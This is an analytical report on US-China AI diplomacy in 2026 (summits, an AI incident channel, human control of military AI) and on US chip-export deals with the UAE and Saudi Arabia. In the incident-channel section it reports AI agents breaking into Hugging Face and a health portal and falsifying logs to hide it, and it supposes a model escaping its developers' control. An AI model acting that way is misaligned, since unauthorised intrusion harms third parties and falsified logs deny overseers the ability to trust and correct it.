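Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the last day, Foreign Minister Wang Yi described the results at length. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) covers trade, Taiwan, student exchanges and the Middle East, but not AI. Four days later, a ministry spokesman said in reply to a question that the leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned no commitment beyond the talks.

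China had its own reasons to talk. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing had begun to worry about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. American companies might build agents that are very good at hacking and withhold them from China, leaving Chinese telephone networks and other infrastructure exposed. In that case, China would benefit from shared rules on misuse and crisis communication. But the contributor also expects Beijing to develop agents quickly because it sees them as a chance to leap ahead.

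*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen 2026) reported that the two governments planned talks for September, their first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Trump then received Xi in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026), but each government published a list of outcomes.

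China's foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November. The Straits Times reported that the White House account was similar but used the administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) and claimed that both leaders had agreed to it. The Chinese statement kept "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

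Neither government defined an "incident", but experts who spoke to VOA suggested several definitions. Paul Triolo thought an AI agent that broke into websites in the other country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

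The channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if similar agents entered Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that it was not attacking. To use the channel in these cases, the United States would have had to make the embarrassing admission that an American company's agents were responsible.

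Each side could check only some of the other's reporting. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, American investigators might trace the attack and check whether Beijing had reported it. But if a Chinese model escaped its developers' control inside a closed laboratory and did no damage abroad, American officials might never know that Beijing had failed to report it.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is for each country to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Both are political judgements that don't depend on whether engineers could verify more.

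### Chip restrictions and the Shenzhen understanding

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The next day, China threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead. Yet in its account of the leaders' meeting, China called for cooperation on AI safety and did not mention the chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

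China had used the AI talks in Geneva two years earlier to complain about American restrictions, but in Shenzhen it seems to have kept the two subjects apart, at least in public. This suggests that chip controls, however much they slow Chinese laboratories, do not prevent talks that require little of China. Beijing might still demand chips in return for a real limit on training.

The two governments described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Xi told Trump that they should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the official Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent was more specific on American television the next day, saying that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military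 SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, by contrast, had published wording.

Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The second wording might allow an army to let software choose a single drone's target, which the first would rule out.

China has used narrow definitions before. In 2018 it told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them by five characteristics, including that nobody could stop them once they had started and that they killed indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would not have restricted most military AI.

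Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. A human would then be involved in each decision without controlling it.

The United States has been moving in the same direction. In June, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order also directed officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. On 30 September, days after the Washington summit, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*,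 2026). American policy already requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could build this command and still claim to honour the understanding.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details or timetable, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). That week he had told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but would accept terms that he and Xi negotiate.

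Such terms might not last after Trump and Xi leave office. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The incident channel had made little progress by that standard when the Shenzhen meeting took place, as it was still unclear what the channel would cover or how it would work.

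Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Because the White House has said it will ask the G20 not to create new oversight bodies, the two governments are more likely to settle any further details between themselves.

The main steps compare as follows:

| Step | What the governments agreed | Could the other side check? | Known change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | To cooperate on AI's risks | Hardly, because the wording is so general | More summits and a shared scientific report |
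| Nuclear statement, 2024 | To keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
| AI dialogue, May and September 2026 | To exchange views on risks and benefits | Yes, each side knows whether the other takes part | Officials have discussed AI risks |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | To communicate about AI incidents | Partly, when an incident crosses the border | None yet |
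| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | To involve humans in major military operations, according to Bessent | No | None |

Neither side has publicly offered the other a binding limit on frontier AI, so this record cannot show which of them would reject one. China turned down the more specific texts in 2024. The United States has since opposed global rules more openly than China, which calls for them in terms that would require little of it.

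### What Beijing asks for and what it enforces at home

Chinese officials often talk about the dangers of AI, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 that reckless competition between countries could lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that humans must be able to press "the stop button" at critical moments. The collection also includes scientists who lead China's AI safety institute, such as Andrew Yao, who has called for attention to "existential risks".

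The collection shows that senior Chinese officials can discuss catastrophic risk in public, but it does not show how common their views are. MIRI, which wants an international halt, chose the statements to show China's willingness to coordinate. The scientists it quotes, who do not make policy, go further than the officials, none of whom offers to limit Chinese training runs or admit inspectors.

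China set out its position more fully in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It supported an international AI institution under the United Nations and called for testing AI systems and keeping them under human control. But it also said that every country has an equal right to develop AI whatever its "social system", and it opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. It also opposed unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, which would include American chip controls. The initiative mentions privacy and discrimination but not freedom of expression.

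If other governments accepted all of this, China would have better access to chips and a stronger argument against foreign criticism of its censorship. It pursued similar aims in the UN cybercrime negotiations. Its concern about accidents may still be sincere, since a government can fear both a rogue AI system and its own critics.

In 2025 Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI, including government policies and company rules, which they read in their original languages. They coded the risks each document mentioned and the ways it proposed to govern them, then looked for overlap. They found strong or moderate agreement on subjects including the reliability of AI systems, the transparency of algorithms, and the need to involve many groups in governing AI.

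These subjects could give the new dialogue an agenda, but the two countries can mean different things by the same word. In China, transparency often means that a company registers its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the agency that also runs internet censorship. In an American document, it might mean telling customers how a system reached its decision. The comparison also came out before both governments published new AI plans in July 2025, so it may overstate how much they still agree.

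Domestic rules are better evidence of priorities than speeches because officials have to enforce them. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to assess and register many chatbots before offering them to the public. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks for companies to test for. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. A company must have at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

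The Cyberspace Administration enforces the rules, and during a 2025 campaign it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including unregistered ones and apps that created fake nude images. But the 2023 rules do not apply to models that developers don't offer to the public, so a laboratory can train a more powerful model for its own research, or for the army, without following them. China's most strictly enforced AI rules concern the content that models produce for the public, which fits Wang's criticism of Beijing's definition of "AI safety".

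Neither the United States nor China now has the domestic rules it would need to keep a promise about frontier training. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, and that rules out mandatory licences. China could probably impose a limit on its companies faster than the United States could, since it already requires them to register.

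### Signs of legitimation

If AI diplomacy strengthened the Chinese government's standing, its officials and newspapers would probably advertise the agreements, but they have done so only to some extent. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the Washington summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed Trump had asked for AI talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. They pointed to the partnerships China had formed at its Shanghai conference in July. The talks therefore helped them tell Chinese readers that their country was winning.

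China's official accounts of the summits give AI much less attention. Wang Yi left it out of his briefing in May, and in November the foreign ministry did not announce the understanding on military decisions. The Straits Times reported that Bessent, by contrast, called that understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

The summits probably did more for Xi's standing than anything in the AI texts. In May, Wang Yi said a stable relationship required both countries to respect each other's "social systems" and "core interests". This was China's interpretation of a phrase the leaders had agreed on, and Wang did not claim that Trump had accepted it. In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and praised their special relationship, as he might have done at a summit that dealt only with trade.

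The 29 countries that signed up to China's AI organisation are the clearest sign of recognition abroad. By signing, they accepted China as a leading partner in AI, though many may mainly want its technology. The way state media presented the AI agreements gives some support to the claim that they legitimise the Communist Party, but no published poll shows whether any of them made Chinese citizens more supportive of their government.

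### How much easy promises reveal

China has taken part in most of these steps and has not visibly broken any commitments it made in them. This is only slightly encouraging, because a government that intended to cheat on a serious limit would have had little reason to behave differently.

Suppose again that American officials see a 30% chance that Beijing would keep a burdensome limit on AI. Suppose also that a government that would keep the limit is 95% likely to take an easy step, such as attending talks, and that one that would cheat is 90% likely to take it. After one such step, the officials should raise their estimate only to 31%. After six, they should raise it to about 37%, or less if all six came from the same wish for calm relations.

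A step that hurt Beijing's own interests would be stronger evidence of its honesty. For example, if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing could report it before foreigners found out. If an honest government would do this 60% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time, a single report would raise the estimated probability that Beijing is honest from 30% to 56%. American officials could draw that conclusion only if they later confirmed that the report was true and reasonably complete.

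Chinese officials have to judge the United States in the same way. They have seen Washington offer talks and tighten chip controls in the same week, and they know that a later president could abandon anything Trump agrees to. They would learn more from an American report of an incident like the Hugging Face attack, made before journalists found out, than from another joint statement. The incident channel could give each government its first real evidence of whether the other will admit something it would rather hide, though it limits neither country's AI.

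## AI infrastructure agreements with the Gulf monarchies

China has conceded little in its AI agreements so far, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have made larger concessions because the data centres they want depend on American chips. In return, their ruling families are gaining computing capacity that few other governments have.

The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies, of which Abu Dhabi is the most powerful. The UAE's main AI company is G42. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and also serves as national security adviser and head of the sovereign wealth fund. Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs.

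### From Microsoft's investment to licence-free chips

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. The companies also signed binding security assurances that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that if G42 broke them, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London rather than rely on Emirati courts. That year G42 also gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

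During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a much larger project. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a data centre of 1 gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, within a planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a draft agreement that would have let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. Nvidia announced plans to supply Humain with hundreds of thousands of chips over five years.

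American officials held up chip sales to G42 because they feared that China would gain access to the technology, Middle East Eye reported. In November 2025, the Commerce Department finally allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

In July 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went further for the UAE. Its rule, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets three groups receive advanced chips without a licence:

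- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, with no end date.
- **G42 and its cloud division, Core42**, until 6 April 2027. After that they must have become American companies or have applied successfully to keep their status.
- **Eight American companies**, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with no end date.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned corporations. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment.

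The UAE won this access largely through its conduct in the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran. Its air force struck Iran dozens of times, and its officials lobbied the White House directly, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that being a good partner against Iran does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

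### What is planned and what has arrived

Construction has lagged well behind announcements. Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reported that in January 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, expected the Abu Dhabi campus to grow by 200 to 500 megawatts (MW) every quarter. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), it was still unclear in late October how far the first phase had progressed.

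| | Plan or permission | Known progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | Only the first phase is under way |
| Stargate UAE, the first phase | 1 GW, with 200 MW in 2026 | Builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings by August |
| Chips for the UAE | 35,000 for G42 in 2025, then licence-free purchases | A first batch had arrived by May, of undisclosed size |
| Chips for Humain | 35,000, with an expected need of 400,000 over four years | Chips were arriving by February, in undisclosed numbers |
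| Humain's October deal with Nvidia | 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips | The first 14 MW was due to start by the end of the year |
| Humain's data centre for xAI | 500 MW | None reported |

A manager at the developer, Khazna, gave the details of the buildings in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* gives Humain's estimate of its needs. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that most of the October deal is for 2027 and still needs final agreements.

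The first part of that deal puts about 6,000 chips in 14 MW. At that ratio, 35,000 chips would need about 82 MW, less than half of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. That is a small share of the plan but still a lot of computing power. Even if each chip were no faster than an older H100, 35,000 of them could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in just over three days.

The war has also changed the plans. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and in April an Iranian military video named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reported that officials would probably replace the single campus with sites across the country, some of them underground. G42 said work was going as planned. Spreading the chips across more sites might protect them from missiles, but American monitors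 would have to visit more buildings and could see less by satellite.

### The conditions and who checks them

The American government has published the existence of most conditions but few of their terms.

| Condition | What the Gulf side has agreed or done | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The UAE built a "Regulated Technology Environment", with physical controls against diversion and digital controls on access | BIS and the Emirati authorities |
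| Chinese ties | The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China | American officials, by methods they have not described |
| Users | Only approved organisations may receive chips without a licence | BIS |
| Investment | The UAE promised to match its data centre projects with investment in American ones | The US government |

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the security system grew out of an assurance agreement between the two governments and advice from Microsoft. In The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), he calls the system the "gold standard" and says Core42 will not relax it even though the company no longer needs licences. Saudi Arabia's safeguards are less clear. The United States did not disclose them when it approved the first chips, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to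 Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025).

Chinese companies can rent a buyer's chips over the internet without the chips being shipped to China. Peng Xiao says G42 has safeguards against unauthorised remote access. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that since November 2026, data centres anywhere have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power on American chips to companies based in China. To enforce this, BIS has to know who the real customer is, which a foreign subsidiary or reseller can hide.

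BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, but its head considers enforcement understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm with History of Tech* (2026). Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that career staff at the Commerce Department warned of security risks before the July rule, but the administration went ahead. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the UAE now has a status the United States otherwise gives to members of international export control groups, yet it belongs to none of them and has long been a hub for smuggling controlled goods to China and the Middle East.

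### Leaks and enforcement

The most serious known leak happened before these conditions existed. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Middle East Eye, American intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology that China used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles, including software to optimise their flight. The report relies on unnamed sources and concerns G42's own technology, not American chips.

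No public record shows that G42 or Humain has broken the conditions it has accepted since 2024, or that BIS has penalised either company. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public learned of the missile software about three years after the intelligence agencies did. The agencies could already know of a later breach that has not been made public.

The clearest sign that the conditions had some force is that G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and ByteDance shares under American pressure in 2024, before it received most of the chips it hoped for. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, later told Congress that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" on its Chinese ties, according to a news report on MEXC. But G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that is also part of Tahnoon's business network, so the change may have affected G42's holdings more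 than those of Tahnoon, its chairman.

### Whether the Gulf would otherwise turn to China

Supporters argue that if the United States refused to sell, the Gulf states would buy from China and lead other countries to do the same. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that setting security standards now gives emerging markets a reason to choose American over Chinese technology.

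China could not have replaced the United States as the chip supplier for the largest data centres in 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would stay in China. A one-gigawatt data centre would hold about 430,000 chips at the ratio of chips to power in Humain's deal. The threat is more realistic for smaller systems, and it will become more realistic for large ones if Chinese production grows. China can already supply surveillance systems, as the research on its exports shows.

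Critics reply that the United States had other places to build. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* argues that many allied countries would be more reliable hosts. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* accepts that cheap energy still favours the Gulf, but notes that the war has threatened the region's main advantage, its speed of construction. Neither objection addresses the worry about China, because a Gulf state without American data centres would still want some of its own.

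### Surveillance and the rulers' hold on power

The published conditions are mostly about keeping technology away from China. The July rule sets no condition on using the chips to watch the UAE's own residents. The rule also makes it easier for Emirati agencies to receive items that the United States restricts for "crime control" reasons, a category that includes some police equipment. Larry Ellison of Oracle has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, presumably including the security services.

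Researchers and human rights groups have documented what those services did with older tools. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had sent the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor links that would have installed spyware on his iPhone. He has been in prison since 2017. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the UAE was using ToTok, a popular messaging app, to spy on its users, which ToTok's founders denied. Company records listed G42 as a shareholder in the app. In 2022 a Saudi appeals court sentenced the doctoral student Salma al-Shehab to 34 years in prison for her Twitter posts. Later rulings shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

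These governments did all this without frontier chips, so the cases show what the rulers are willing to do but not how much the new data centres will help them. Governments could use language models to read everyone's messages instead of only those of a few suspects. But an agency could do this with a capable public model on far fewer than 35,000 chips, so limiting the size of the data centres would do little to prevent it.

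The agreements may entrench the rulers in other ways. The November 2025 approval coincided with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to Washington since 2018, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025). Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and American intelligence later concluded that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The visit probably did more for his standing than the chips. The financial benefit is less obvious than in the research on investment treaties, because the Gulf states are also sending a great deal of money abroad, including the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest in the United States. But if the data centres succeed, they could give both ruling families an income that does not depend on oil.

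### Dependence on supply

An agreement between rivals needs inspections because neither side controls what the other needs. The United States can punish a Gulf state more simply, by no longer selling it chips. The loss L in the earlier formula for the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, A/(A + L), would then be mostly the value of future deliveries.

Suppose that secretly renting computing power to a Chinese company would be worth as much to Humain as 50,000 chips. While Humain is still waiting for 365,000 of the 400,000 chips it expects to need, a 12% chance of detection is enough to deter it. When it is waiting for only 50,000, deterring it takes a 50% chance. American leverage therefore weakens as the chips arrive, unless the buyer keeps needing newer ones, which it probably will for some years. No rival yet matches Nvidia's chips for training, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm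 need the same American approval, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

The threat to stop selling also has to be credible, and the UAE can make it hard to carry out. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) notes that Emirati funds have invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and that G42's own investors, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, have influence in Washington. The United States also wants to keep its military bases in the UAE.

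Trump's family has a financial interest too. Four days before his second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Kessler says he did not discuss the chips with the family or the company's executives. Two senators asked the State Department's watchdog to investigate officials' role in the chip deal. Middle East Eye reported that the watchdog replied without committing to an investigation. Whatever the motives for the chip sales, a government whose leader has profited from a partner may find it harder to punish that partner.

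The 6 April 2027 deadline will give some evidence of how the United States uses its leverage. G42 held exploratory talks in September about selling a majority stake to American companies. Under American ownership, it would answer to American courts as well as to a supplier, which would constrain it even after the chips had arrived. But it would lose its main argument to foreign governments, which is that American law cannot reach the data they keep on its computers. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its present status than to restructure G42. The deadline does not apply to Emirati government agencies, so the armed forces and security services can keep buying chips whoever owns G42, unless Washington changes the rule.
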